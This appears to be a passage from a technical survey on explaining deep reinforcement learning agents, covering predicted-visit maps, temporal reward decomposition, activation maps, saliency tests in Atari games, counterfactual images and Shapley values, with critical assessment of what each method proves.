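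In the third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the map differed from a simulation even though the agent was fairly stable. The simulation always produced the same path from a given start, but the agent's table grouped all positions and speeds into only 162 states. Many different situations shared one entry, so the map was spread over many possible futures. This kind of mismatch may come from a coarse description of the state rather than a fault in training.

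### Why the guarantee fails for deep networks

In a large task, a second network with its own weights θ_h has to estimate the map. Its loss follows the same pattern as the table update:

$$L_H = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma H(s',a^+;\theta_h^-) - H(s,a;\theta_h)\Big\rVert^2$$

(The paper prints s instead of s′ in the target, which appears to be a slip.)

Both networks start with random weights, so the map doesn't match the Q-values even before the first update. Setting all the outputs to zero at the start wouldn't make the proof hold for networks. An update to the tables moves one Q-value and its map by the same fraction towards their targets, but an update to the networks also changes the outputs for other states, and the two networks change them differently.

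The map is also much larger than the Q-values it explains. In the pole-balancing task, the Q-network has two outputs and the belief network has 648. Based on the layer sizes Yau and colleagues list, the belief network has about 4 million weights, roughly 60 times as many as the Q-network. Their maps for a deep Q-learning taxi agent were similar to those from the table but fuzzier. They acknowledge that their method works best on tasks that suit tables. For larger tasks, they suggest predicting visits to a few concepts that people understand, such as having a pinned piece in chess.

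A related design avoids the mismatch by computing the Q-value from predicted visits. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) describes the successor representation, a method from 1993 for predicting discounted visits to each state. In a deep version, one network learns features of the state, and the agent multiplies their expected discounted sums by learned reward weights, so the parts add up to the Q-value by construction. But the learned features have no names, so a developer may find the parts no easier to interpret than the Q-value itself.

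Discounting also makes a belief map ambiguous about time. With γ = 0.9, an entry of 0.81 can mean a visit that is certain to happen in two steps or an 81% chance of a visit now.

### Predicting each of the next rewards

Temporal reward decomposition (TRD) recovers when an agent expects rewards, but not which states it expects to reach. In *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) replace each Q-value with N + 1 outputs. The first N are the expected discounted rewards at each of the next N steps, and the last is the expected sum of all discounted rewards after that. Like the values of separate reward components, these outputs add up to the ordinary Q-value.

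Their example is a drone that can fly up to a treasure worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With γ = 0.95, the expected discounted rewards are:

| Route | Now | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The two Q-values are close, but the rows show that one route earns a single late reward and the other earns four coins earlier. Both routes earn 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

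To train the outputs, the algorithm shifts the next state's predictions back by one place. Write q₀ to q_{N−1} for the individual steps and q_N for the remainder. The targets are

$$y_0 = r, \qquad y_i = \gamma\, q_{i-1}(s',a^+)\ \ (1 \le i \le N-1), \qquad y_N = \gamma\big[q_{N-1}(s',a^+) + q_N(s',a^+)\big]$$

and the loss compares each output with its own target:

$$L_{\text{TRD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\big(y_i - q_i(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

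The greedy action a⁺ has the highest total. The shift is needed because a reward three steps away from the next state is four steps away from the current state. The targets add up to the usual deep Q-learning target.

Towers and colleagues first trained only the total with the ordinary loss, but the separate outputs did not converge to the right values. As in the dueling network, different sets of outputs can add up to the same total.

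Developers can also let each output cover several steps. Six outputs of five steps each cover the same period as thirty single-step outputs, but give less precise timing.

### Converting an existing agent

Towers and colleagues started from published deep Q-learning agents for three Atari games and trained new agents to imitate them. They used QDagger, which penalises a student agent for choosing different actions from its teacher. The students learned from the teacher's replay memory for a million steps and then played for another 4 million. Each run took about seven hours on one graphics processor.

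For one setting, with N = 25 and a single random seed, the scores were:

| Game | Original agent | TRD agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399.0 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324.0 | 1,444.0 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,433.0 | 2,756.0 |

The TRD agents had extra training, so their higher scores don't show that decomposition improves play. Across all settings and three seeds, the students approached their teachers' scores, and larger values of N didn't visibly reduce performance. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274.

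Converting an agent produces a new agent with different weights. Its predictions faithfully explain its own choices, because it acts on their sum, but they may not explain an odd move by the original. A developer investigating a failure would first need to check whether the converted agent fails in the same state. A belief map can leave the original agent's learning unchanged, but then the explanation comes from a separate network that the agent never uses.

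### What the timing reveals

For their examples, Towers and colleagues used agents that predict 40 steps ahead. In one Space Invaders state, the network predicted a reward about every eight or nine steps, which fits how often the agent can shoot aliens. The first two predictions were sharp peaks at steps 6 and 15, while the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40. In Breakout, the rewards were about 15 steps apart.

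Clipping rewards makes these numbers easier to interpret. If the reward at a step can only be 0 or 1, an undiscounted expected reward of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a reward at that step. But the chances for separate steps don't show how the events are connected. A 50% chance at step 30 and another at step 31 could mean that the agent will get exactly one reward, at either step, or that it has an even chance of getting both or neither.

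The 40 steps may also account for only a small part of the Q-value. With γ = 0.99 and steady rewards, they make up 33% of the total, and the remaining 67% is in the last output. Covering 90% of the total would take about 230 steps.

In Seaquest, the researchers compared firing now with doing nothing. The difference between the two predictions had one spike in each direction and then settled near zero. Firing brought about the same reward as waiting, only a little sooner. This may help explain why action gaps in Seaquest are so small. At γ = 0.99, moving a reward of 1 from step 5 to step 9 lowers its discounted value by only about 0.04, which is the average gap reported for that game.

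These charts are hard to understand for people without training in the field. In the 2025 Ms. Pacman comparison by Towers and colleagues, participants had to identify an agent's goal. They gave a summary of TRD predictions lower ratings for confidence, ease and understanding than the other three explanations.

### Events, fuel and traffic

A prediction that a penalty is likely at step 6 doesn't show what will cause it. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) predicts the probability of named events at each future step. The method learns the expected discounted count of an event over one step, two steps and so on. Subtracting each count from the next and dividing out the discount gives the event's probability at a single step.

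The method can learn these counts for a finished policy from data collected by a more exploratory one, so it also covers actions that the finished policy would not choose. The ambiguity theorem therefore matters less in practice, because a developer can collect new experience after training and use it to learn the policy's likely future. The developer still cannot recover the experience behind the original estimate this way.

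Ruggeri and colleagues added fuel and traffic to the Taxi task. On each move, the taxi uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic. With 10 units of fuel, the predictions showed the taxi picking up the passenger at steps 4 to 5 and dropping them off at about step 10, usually without refuelling. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and arrive at steps 23 to 29. The first plan carried some risk of running out of fuel at step 10, so the researchers suggest a developer could raise the penalty for running out. They did not retrain the agent to see whether this worked.

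Ruggeri and colleagues checked the predictions against exact probabilities, which is rarely possible in studies of explanations. For drop-offs after rejected actions, the typical error was about 1 percentage point, but the largest error in each run averaged 44 points. For running out of fuel, the largest errors averaged 17 points for chosen actions and 34 for rejected ones. Most errors were underestimates. They call the explanations reliable and trustworthy, which is fair for the average case, but a developer comparing a safe-looking alternative with the chosen action could be relying on one of the worst predictions.

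If a simulator is available, a developer can use it to explore possible futures without training a new predictor. *SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) builds a tree of these futures by sampling actions from a policy, simulating where each one leads, and repeating this from the resulting states. The paper demonstrates the method on traffic lights.

For a Q-network, the algorithm first turns the Q-values into probabilities by making each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. If two actions' Q-values differ by 0.04, the tree gives them chances of 51% and 49%, while a greedy agent always takes the action with the higher value. It would take nearly 7,000 samples for that action to have a 95% chance of being sampled more often than the other. The algorithm also simulates only one outcome for each action, so in a random environment it can miss a rare accident.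 Following the greedy action and repeating the simulation many times would describe a deep Q-learning agent more accurately.

### Whether a predicted future is an intention

An ordinary deep Q-learning agent chooses an action by comparing a single total for each one. Yau and colleagues call their maps explanations of what an agent intends, which suggests that the agent considered an outcome and chose its action to bring it about, but ordinary deep Q-learning has no such step.

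With Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), the agent still chooses actions by their total predicted value. Moving part of an action's value from step 3 to step 30 without changing the total would not change the agent's choice. The prediction describes what probably follows from the choice, but its timing doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

The thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines intention as the state of the world that an agent plans towards, and argues that for reinforcement learning agents it can only be inferred as a matter of degree. The thesis measures intention by how close a policy comes to achieving an outcome as effectively as possible. If the best policy for causing a collision succeeds 90% of the time and the best policy for avoiding one still crashes 10% of the time, an agent that crashes in 30% of runs is a quarter of the way from the best avoidance policy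 to the best collision policy. This measure uses only behaviour, so it can't show whether the agent represents the collision.

A stricter standard requires the agent to form a plan, evaluate it and act because of it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They found signals inside the network that predicted where the agent would go and push boxes. When they altered these signals in the network's last layer to favour a longer route, the agent took that route in 98.8% of tests, compared with 27.8% for random alterations of similar size. For box routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

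That agent has a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step and does several rounds of computation before each move, so the result doesn't show that a standard Q-network plans. A belief map couldn't pass this test either, because the agent doesn't use it to choose actions. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) also found, in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, that the plans of agents built to plan predicted future actions and events much better than the activations of other agents did. For a deep Q-learning agent, "predicted outcome" is a safer description than "intention".

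### When the prediction is wrong

A prediction may be wrong because the agent's own estimate is wrong, as in the blackjack example, or because the explanation misrepresents that estimate. Yau and colleagues warn that the second error is possible with deep networks and could lead developers to make harmful corrections or blame the wrong party for an accident.

Multiplying the belief map by the rewards and comparing the result with the Q-value catches some of these errors. A mismatch means that the map doesn't explain the Q-value, but a match doesn't prove that the map is right. In a taxi task where every move has the same penalty, two routes of equal length have the same total. A belief network that shows the taxi taking the wrong one would pass the check, even though the map is meant to distinguish such routes.

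The developer therefore also needs to run the agent many times and count its discounted visits. If the map matches the Q-value but not the counts, the fault is probably in what the agent has learned or in a state description that is too coarse. For TRD, the equivalent test compares each step's prediction with the average reward received at that step. Towers and colleagues compared the total Q-values with those of the original agents, which does not test the timing, because errors at different steps can cancel out in the total, just as errors in reward components can.

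Unfamiliar inputs are harder to handle because they can cause errors in both networks. In the mirror-image corridor, as the agent steps into the pit, a belief network trained with the goal on the right may predict that the agent will reach the goal. This prediction would help explain the agent's mistake if the belief network had learned the same shortcut as the Q-network, but the two networks have different weights, so a developer can't assume they fail in the same way.

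## Looking at hidden activations and influential pixels in Atari agents

A Breakout agent's prediction of a reward in 15 steps doesn't show whether the network computed it from the ball, the paddle or the score at the top of the screen. To find out, researchers have examined the input pixels and the activations of the last hidden layer, which directly determine the Q-values. The resulting visualizations have led developers to real faults, but also to explanations that failed when someone changed the game to test them.

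### Drawing a map from activations

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) studied deep Q-networks trained to play Breakout, Seaquest and Pacman. Each network has 512 units in its last hidden layer, so each game state produces 512 activations. The researchers recorded these activations for 120,000 states per game while the trained agents played. They then plotted each state as a point on a map using t-SNE, a method that places states with similar activations close together.

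The method starts by turning distances between activations into probabilities. If x_i is the list for state i, the chance that state i would pick state j as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\left(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

The width σ_i is smaller where states are crowded, which gives every state about the same effective number of neighbours. The algorithm averages the probabilities in the two directions to get one probability p_ij per pair. It then places a point y_i on the map for each state and computes a probability q_ij for each pair of points, proportional to 1/(1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²). Finally, it moves the points to reduce the mismatch Σ p_ij log(p_ij/q_ij).

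The map has no labels, so Zahavy and colleagues coloured the points by the network's value estimates or by features that they extracted from the game with hand-written code, such as the ball's position, the number of missing bricks or the oxygen left in Seaquest. Clicking on a point showed the game image. The researchers looked for groups of points that shared a feature and followed the agent's path from group to group.

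### Summarising play as a smaller decision process

Zahavy and colleagues also automated part of this work. Their Semi Aggregated Markov Decision Process (SAMDP) replaces the 120,000 states with 15 to 25 clusters, and replaces single button presses with "skills", each of which takes the agent from one cluster to another. The algorithm builds it in four steps:

1. It describes each state by three numbers: its two map coordinates and its estimated value.
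2. It groups the states with a version of K-means, a standard clustering method. This version also takes into account the states just before and after each one, so that clusters follow the agent's path.
3. For each pair of clusters, it measures how often the agent moves from one to the other, how long the move takes and how much reward it brings.
4. It repeats this with different settings and picks a model that does well on four criteria, including how closely its values match the network's and how rarely the agent leaves a cluster.

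None of 10,000 models with random clusters beat the chosen model on these criteria, and its values were very close to the network's estimates. But this agreement doesn't show that the values match real returns, which deep Q-learning often overestimates.

The team also tested the summary as an alarm for poor performance. They measured how the agent moved between clusters in its best and worst episodes, then raised the alarm in new episodes when its moves looked more like those from the worst episodes. Episodes without an alarm scored 36% above the average of all test episodes in Breakout, 20% above it in Seaquest and 4.7% above it in Pacman. Nobody took over from the agent after an alarm, so these results show that the alarm picked out weak episodes, but not that a human would have improved their scores.

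### What the maps showed in each game

In Breakout, the agent first dug a tunnel through the left side of the wall and then kept the ball above the bricks. Three clusters covered the digging, and once the agent entered them, it didn't leave until the tunnel was finished. One small cluster came from a bug in the game emulator that let the ball pass through an unfinished tunnel. Late in the game, the agent kept returning to the same few states, with the ball bouncing in a fixed pattern that missed the last bricks.

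Agents at the time scored about 450 points in Breakout, although two screens of bricks are worth 896. The second screen differs from the first only in the displayed score. The value estimates were sensitive to the score's pixels, so Zahavy and colleagues suspected that the network had tied its predictions to particular scores and couldn't transfer them to the new screen. They suggested training an agent without those pixels but didn't do so.

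In Seaquest, the agent scored about 5,000 points, compared with about 100,000 for human experts. A player earns a large bonus by bringing six divers to the surface. The map separated states by oxygen level and by whether the agent carried a diver, but states with a diver had no higher values than the others. The agent never collected more than two divers and never visited the bottom third of the screen. Zahavy and colleagues attributed this failure to the long delay before the bonus and to reward clipping, which reduced the bonus.

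Reward clipping also affected the Pacman agent. A bonus box worth 100 points sometimes appears in the maze, but states where it was visible had lower values than others. The agent collected the four smaller bonuses, one in each corner, in a set order and at very specific times.

The first frames of an episode caused problems in several games. A new episode has too few frames to complete the stack of four, so the algorithm adds blank ones. The resulting states appeared in separate areas of the map and had wrong value estimates. The researchers suggested repeating the first frame instead, but left this for others to test.

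### What distances and clusters in the map don't prove

The mismatch formula in t-SNE heavily penalizes drawing similar states far apart, but only lightly penalizes drawing very different states close together. Once two groups are far enough apart in the original activations, the distance between them on the map is almost arbitrary. The size of a group also means little, because the adjustable width σ_i makes crowded and spread-out groups look similar. The method can also split a continuous range of states into separate islands, and a different random start can produce a different layout. A developer who wants to claim that two situations look alike to the network should compare the 512 activations directly.

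Even a real difference in activations may have little effect on the agent's choices. Suppose only two activations vary between states. The first ranges from 0 to 100, but its weight in every Q-value is 0.001. The second ranges from 0 to 1, and its weight in the Q-value of "fire" is 5. The map separates states almost entirely by the first activation, which never changes a Q-value by more than 0.1. The second hardly affects the map but can change the Q-value of "fire" by 5.

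Some of the structure would also appear without any learning. Consecutive states share three of their four frames, so they usually produce similar activations and form strands on the map. A network with random weights may well separate a full wall of bricks from an almost empty one. Zahavy and colleagues took the cluster from the emulator bug as evidence that the network had learned the game's dynamics and not only its pixels, but a ball above an unbroken wall also looks unusual. The network's high value estimates for these states are better evidence, because the ball was about to earn many points. Drawing the same map for an untrained network would show which clusters came from training.

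The digging clusters show that the agent behaved in a regular way. Zahavy and colleagues go further and describe a hierarchy of skills, each with its own start and end points. This description of the play is useful, but an agent that picks the highest Q-value at every step could produce the same path.

Later tools also focused on expert users. Junpeng Wang and colleagues built DQNViz to analyse how a deep Q-network trains, using Breakout as the example. Saulières lists it among the interfaces that help experts debug.

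### Measuring which pixels affect a Q-value

A saliency map marks the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which is the rate at which a Q-value changes as pixel x_i gets brighter:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial Q(s,a;\theta)}{\partial x_i}$$

The network can compute this for all pixels in one backward pass, but the gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. The ReLU from the earlier example, with weights 2 and −3 and a bias of 1, outputs zero for the inputs 0 and 1. A tiny change to either input doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero. But if the second input drops from 1 to 0, the output rises from 0 to 1. Similarly, when an object disappears from a game, its pixels change a lot, so the gradient may not predict the effect.

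Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, therefore blurred one small region of the image at a time and measured how much the output changed. If I is the current frame, A(I) a blurred copy and M a soft spot centred on pixel (i, j), the altered frame is

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I\odot(1-M) + A(I)\odot M$$

where ⊙ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position less certain without adding a new object, while covering it with a grey square would create edges that might affect the output themselves. The researchers tested every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 altered copies of an 80-by-80 frame.

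Their agents were actor-critics, which output a score for each action and a separate estimate of the state's value. For a Q-network, the equivalent measure would compare the Q-values before and after blurring:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)\big)^2$$

This measure doesn't show whether the agent's choice depends on a region. If blurring the oxygen bar lowers all four of an agent's Q-values by 2, the saliency is 8, but the greedy action stays the same. If blurring a fish swaps the two highest Q-values, 5.0 and 4.9, the saliency is only 0.01, but the agent chooses a different action. For a developer investigating a bad move, a more useful map would show how blurring each region changes the difference in Q-value between the action the agent chose and the one it should have taken.

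Blurring also can't reveal the importance of something that isn't there. An agent may move left because no enemy is there, but blurring empty black background changes nothing, so that area's saliency is zero.

### Testing saliency maps with a planted hint

Greydanus and colleagues tested their method on agents with a known flaw. They added a few pixels to the top of the screen that indicated the move an expert agent would probably make. One set of agents learned to copy the expert with these hints visible. Control agents learned the same task with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to use the rest of the screen. Both kinds reached human-level scores or better, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games, and the flawed agents' maps highlighted the hint pixels.

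They then showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them. The share who correctly picked the control agent as the more robust rose from 35% to 58%. With the maps, 68% said the flawed agent relied mainly on the hint. Because the plain videos always came first, part of the improvement may have come from watching the agents a second time, although it is hard to suspect the hint pixels without the maps.

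This test shows that the maps can reveal a strong dependence on a fixed part of the screen. It is weaker evidence for the explanations Greydanus and colleagues gave of their other agents' behavior. In Pong, for example, the agent's paddle was salient as the ball approached, but the ball was not. They concluded that the agent was exploiting an opponent whose moves were fully predictable, and that it wouldn't be robust. That is plausible, but they would have had to change the opponent to confirm it.

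In Ms. Pacman, the maps showed that the agents weren't tracking the ghosts. The researchers then checked the reward and found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero instead of a penalty.

### Finding errors in a layer or stream

Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) report the most concrete successes for developers in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* They used guided backpropagation, which traces the gradient from an output back to the pixels but discards negative values at each ReLU. They could start the trace from any layer, or from either stream of a dueling network.

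One of Rosynski and colleagues' Seaquest agents was a dueling network with extra layers for attention and memory. It scored between 3,000 and 3,500 points, about as much as a comparable agent, so its score gave no reason to suspect a bug. But the gradients from the value stream were strong and chaotic, and only the advantage stream seemed to have learned anything. This led them to two programming errors. They had connected a layer in the value stream incorrectly and made a mistake where the two streams merge.

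A second agent, an actor-critic, didn't learn. Its gradients from output to input were exactly zero. The researchers checked the network layer by layer and found that the first three layers had begun to learn but the bidirectional memory layers above them hadn't. When they replaced these with ordinary memory layers, the higher layers immediately began to learn too.

Rosynski and colleagues also wanted to know sooner whether training was working. With one of their new techniques, they could make out game objects in the saliency maps after 325 episodes, when 75% of the agent's actions had been random. The rewards showed signs of learning only after about 1,500 episodes. However, a network that responds to fish hasn't necessarily learned what to do about them. One agent's maps highlighted the oxygen bar, but the agent never learned to surface for air. The researchers had hoped that their action-specific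 maps would highlight the particular fish that an agent was avoiding or aiming at, but they found no sign of this.

The reliability of guided backpropagation is disputed. Earlier work on image classifiers found that its pictures hardly changed when researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers, which suggested that it mostly traces the edges of objects. Rosynski and colleagues argue that this doesn't apply to game-playing agents, because their pictures changed with training and exposed real errors. But none of the experiments they list repeats the test with random weights, which would be the direct way to settle the question. Their debugging examples come from their own work and have no comparison group, but a repaired connection is good evidence that the pictures correctly showed where the error was.

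### Changing the game to test an explanation

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how researchers used saliency maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used the maps to support claims about an agent's behaviour, with 46 claims in all. In 40 of the claims, the researchers proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

Some claims were too vague to test. For example, Zahavy and colleagues wrote in their Seaquest study that the network noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask how anyone could prove a "misunderstanding" wrong. A developer could make the claim testable by replacing the diver with an enemy in the same place. If the network treats the two alike, its Q-values should barely change.

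For these tests, Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers change the game state. Moving a wall of bricks in Toybox produces a normal game image, while blurring or masking pixels may produce one that the game could never show. They tested three explanations on actor-critic agents, using three kinds of saliency map.

Atrey and colleagues tested the popular idea that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, which the high saliency of a gap in the bricks seemed to confirm. If agents do this, a tunnel should be about as salient anywhere in the wall. They mirrored the wall and shifted it sideways, and in some tests also moved the ball and paddle. The tunnel's saliency varied with its position.

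This refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, but the original saliency map may still have been accurate. An agent that always digs on one side, like the one Zahavy and colleagues studied, may never learn to use a tunnel on the other. If so, the mistake was to infer that the agent understands tunnels because that region affects its output.

In saliency maps of an agent playing Amidar, a maze game, the score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000. Over 50 runs of 1,000 steps each, the changes reduced the agent's rewards by different amounts, usually because the agent died early. The score therefore mattered, as the maps suggested. But its saliency followed nearly the same curve in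 every case, and changes in saliency correlated only weakly with changes in reward, with coefficients between 0.04 and 0.27, so a developer couldn't have used the maps to predict which change would reduce rewards the most.

The third explanation was that enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues had formed this impression from watching saliency videos. In 1,000 recorded frames, distance and saliency had a statistically significant correlation for two of the five enemies, but both correlations were weak and they had opposite signs. When the researchers moved the enemies closer or farther away, distance had almost no effect on saliency, with all correlation coefficients between −0.07 and 0.04.

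Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. They recommend stating each hypothesis in a fixed form that names the salient objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the behaviour that should follow. Their experiments show that three reasonable-looking explanations could fail in simple tests, but they cover only two games and one kind of agent, so they don't show how often saliency-based explanations fail.

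### Pictures of states where the agent would act differently

A saliency map marks a region but doesn't show how that region would have to change for the agent to act differently. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) trained a network that takes a game image and produces a similar one in which the agent should prefer another action. In Seaquest, for instance, it added an enemy on the left to show when the submarine would turn around and fire, which blurring the empty water there would not have revealed.

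Their agents, again actor-critics, turn the 256 activations of the last hidden layer into a probability for each action. The method works in three steps:

1. An encoder compresses the game image into 16 numbers and learns to remove information about the agent's choice. A generator learns to rebuild the image from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities.
2. The algorithm changes a compressed version of the agent's activations as little as possible until a different action becomes the most likely.
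3. The generator draws a new image from the original 16 numbers and the new action probabilities.

If z₀ is the compressed version of the original activations, D converts a compressed list back into activations and a′ is the other action, the second step solves

$$\min_z \lVert z - z_0\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \arg\max_a \pi(D(z),a) = a'$$

The condition applies only to the altered activations, so the agent might not choose a′ if it saw the finished picture. The generator also learns which images usually accompany which action probabilities. If two objects tend to move together in the game, it may change both, even if the agent's choice depends on only one. Some pictures showed impossible game states, including one with two submarines.

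The main experiment used two Space Invaders agents with nearly equal scores. Olson and colleagues had masked the part of the screen showing one agent's own ship, so its input didn't include the ship's position. This flaw was hard to see in its play. Sixty people who weren't machine learning experts first watched one complete game by each agent and said which they thought was malfunctioning. Half then saw 20 counterfactual images made by the generator. The other half saw real frames, picked from 25 million, in which the agent's activations were similar but it took a different action. Everyone then answered the question again.

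| Correct answers | After the videos only | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed agent, generated images (30 people) | 57% | 90% |
| Flawed agent, real frames (30 people) | 63% | 47% |
| Exact flaw, generated images | 0% | 60% |
| Exact flaw, real frames | 0% | 17% |

The 57% comes from the same 30 people, after they had watched the videos but before they saw any explanation. The people who saw real frames had the same practice and, before answering again, saw the same kind of chart summarising their own answers, but they didn't improve. This suggests that the rise to 90% wasn't due only to practice or the chart. The real-frames group's drop from 63% to 47% wasn't statistically significant, and their 17% for the exact flaw is close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Many found the real frames confusing, because even the closest match could look very different from the original.

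The generated images revealed the flaw because the flawed agent's ship never moved in them. A follow-up, *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), found the same with its own image generator. For a normal agent, though, both methods moved the ship only sometimes, so a single image with an unmoved ship is weak evidence of the flaw. Olson and colleagues also used a different generator setting for the flawed agent to make its images change more visibly. The participants had an easier task than most developers do, since they knew that one of the two agents was flawed and chose the flaw from a list of four objects.

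### Which claims need an intervention

A developer who suspected that the ship was masked out of the network's input could confirm it without generated images by moving only the ship in the game. The masked input would not change, so every output of the network would stay exactly the same. The generated images are useful for raising the suspicion in the first place.

Other claims divide in a similar way:

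| Claim | What would establish it |
|---|---|
| Two states have similar activations | Comparing the activations |
| No gradient reaches a layer | Printing the gradient |
| Blurring a region changes a Q-value | The blur test itself |
| The agent relies on the score | Changing the score and measuring its play |
| The agent aims at tunnels | Moving the tunnel and watching where it sends the ball |
| The agent exploits a predictable opponent | Changing how the opponent moves |

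The claims in the first three rows are about the network's computation on a given input, and a developer can check them by calculation. The claims in the last three rows are about objects and behaviour, so checking them requires changing the game.

For a Q-network, the developer would save a state, change one object, recompute all the Q-values and see whether the greedy action changes. The object has to move in all four frames of the stack, because moving it only in the last one would make it seem to jump across the screen. A second change of similar size, made to something irrelevant, helps as a comparison. If moving a decoration changes the Q-values as much as moving the enemy does, the network may be reacting to an unfamiliar image. The developer can then let the agent play on from both states to see whether the difference in Q-values changes its behaviour.

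### Dividing a predicted return among features

Changing one object at a time can miss combinations. In Seaquest, low oxygen matters more or less depending on whether there is a diver on board, because surfacing without one costs a life. Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging a feature's effect over every order in which the features could become known. If F is the set of n features and v(C) is the prediction when only those in C are known, the share of feature i is

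$$\phi_i = \sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

Suppose an agent predicts a return of 10 in some state, while its average prediction over all states is 4. Knowing only the oxygen level would give a prediction of 6, and knowing only about the diver would give 5. Oxygen adds 2 if it comes first and 5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 3.5. The diver adds 1 or 4, so its share is 2.5. The two shares add up to 6, the difference between 10 and 4.

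*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) shows that only Shapley values divide a predicted return among features in a way that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the prediction and its average, features with equal effects must get equal shares, a feature with no effect must get nothing, and the shares for a sum of two predictions must be the sums of their separate shares. Developers who want one overall score per feature can't get it by averaging the contributions to an action's probability over the states an agent visits, because that average is zero for every feature. For example, if an agent moves left whenever the ball is on the left, which is half the time, the ball's position adds 0.5 to the probability of "left" in those states and subtracts 0.5 in the others. Averaging the absolute values of the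 contributions avoids this.

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes three things that a developer can divide among features: the probability of an action, the return the agent predicts, and the actual return. Dividing the predicted return explains the network's estimate, even when that estimate is wrong. If the network predicts 10 but the agent can expect only 7, the shares still add up to the difference between 10 and the average prediction. To learn how much the agent's success depends on a feature, as Atrey and colleagues did with the score in Amidar, the developer has to divide the actual return.

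An exact calculation is impossible for raw pixels because there are too many combinations. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and 20 have about a million, while a stack of four Atari frames contains 28,224 pixels. Developers can reduce the number of combinations by treating whole objects as features, but then they have to decide in advance which objects might matter. If nobody lists the score as a feature, developers can't use the shares to find out that the agent depends on it.

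## Reading the network's weights directly

Saliency maps and Shapley values explain a Q-network's output for inputs the developer has chosen. The weights are the same for every input, so anything a developer can establish from them also holds for states the agent has never reached. But a developer can learn very little from a single weight without considering the others.

### A network with two hidden units

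Suppose a small robot measures its distance x to an obstacle, in metres, and can either drive forward or turn. Its Q-network has two ReLUs:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5-x)$$

$$Q(\text{forward}) = 10\,h_1 + 10\,h_2, \qquad Q(\text{turn}) = 6$$

| Distance | h₁ | h₂ | Q(forward) | Q(turn) | Greedy action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 6 | turn |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 3 | 6 | turn |
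| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | turn |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 8 | 6 | forward |

By reading the weights of a network this small, a developer can find something odd that watching the current robot drive would not reveal. The second unit becomes active close to the obstacle, and its output weight of 10 raises the value of driving forward. The network therefore outputs a higher value for driving forward when the robot is touching the obstacle than when it is 20 centimetres away. The robot still turns, because the value of turning is 6 and the value of driving forward is 5. But if further training lowered Q(turn) to 4, the robot would drive forward whenever it was less than 10 centimetres from the obstacle.

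Replacing the first unit with ReLU(100x − 20) and changing its output weight from 10 to 0.1 leaves every Q-value the same at every distance, because the new unit outputs exactly 100 times as much as the old one and the smaller output weight cancels the difference. This works for any ReLU and any positive factor. If the first unit had used a different input, such as the battery level, a developer who ranked inputs by the size of their weights would now rate the battery 100 times as important as before, even though the robot behaves identically.

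A large weight may also just reflect the units in which an input is measured. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) describes a network trained to drive a car out of a valley. The weights on the car's velocity were as high as 17, while no other input had a weight above 0.8. But the velocity stays between −0.07 and 0.07, so even a weight of 17 adds at most 1.2 to a unit's sum.

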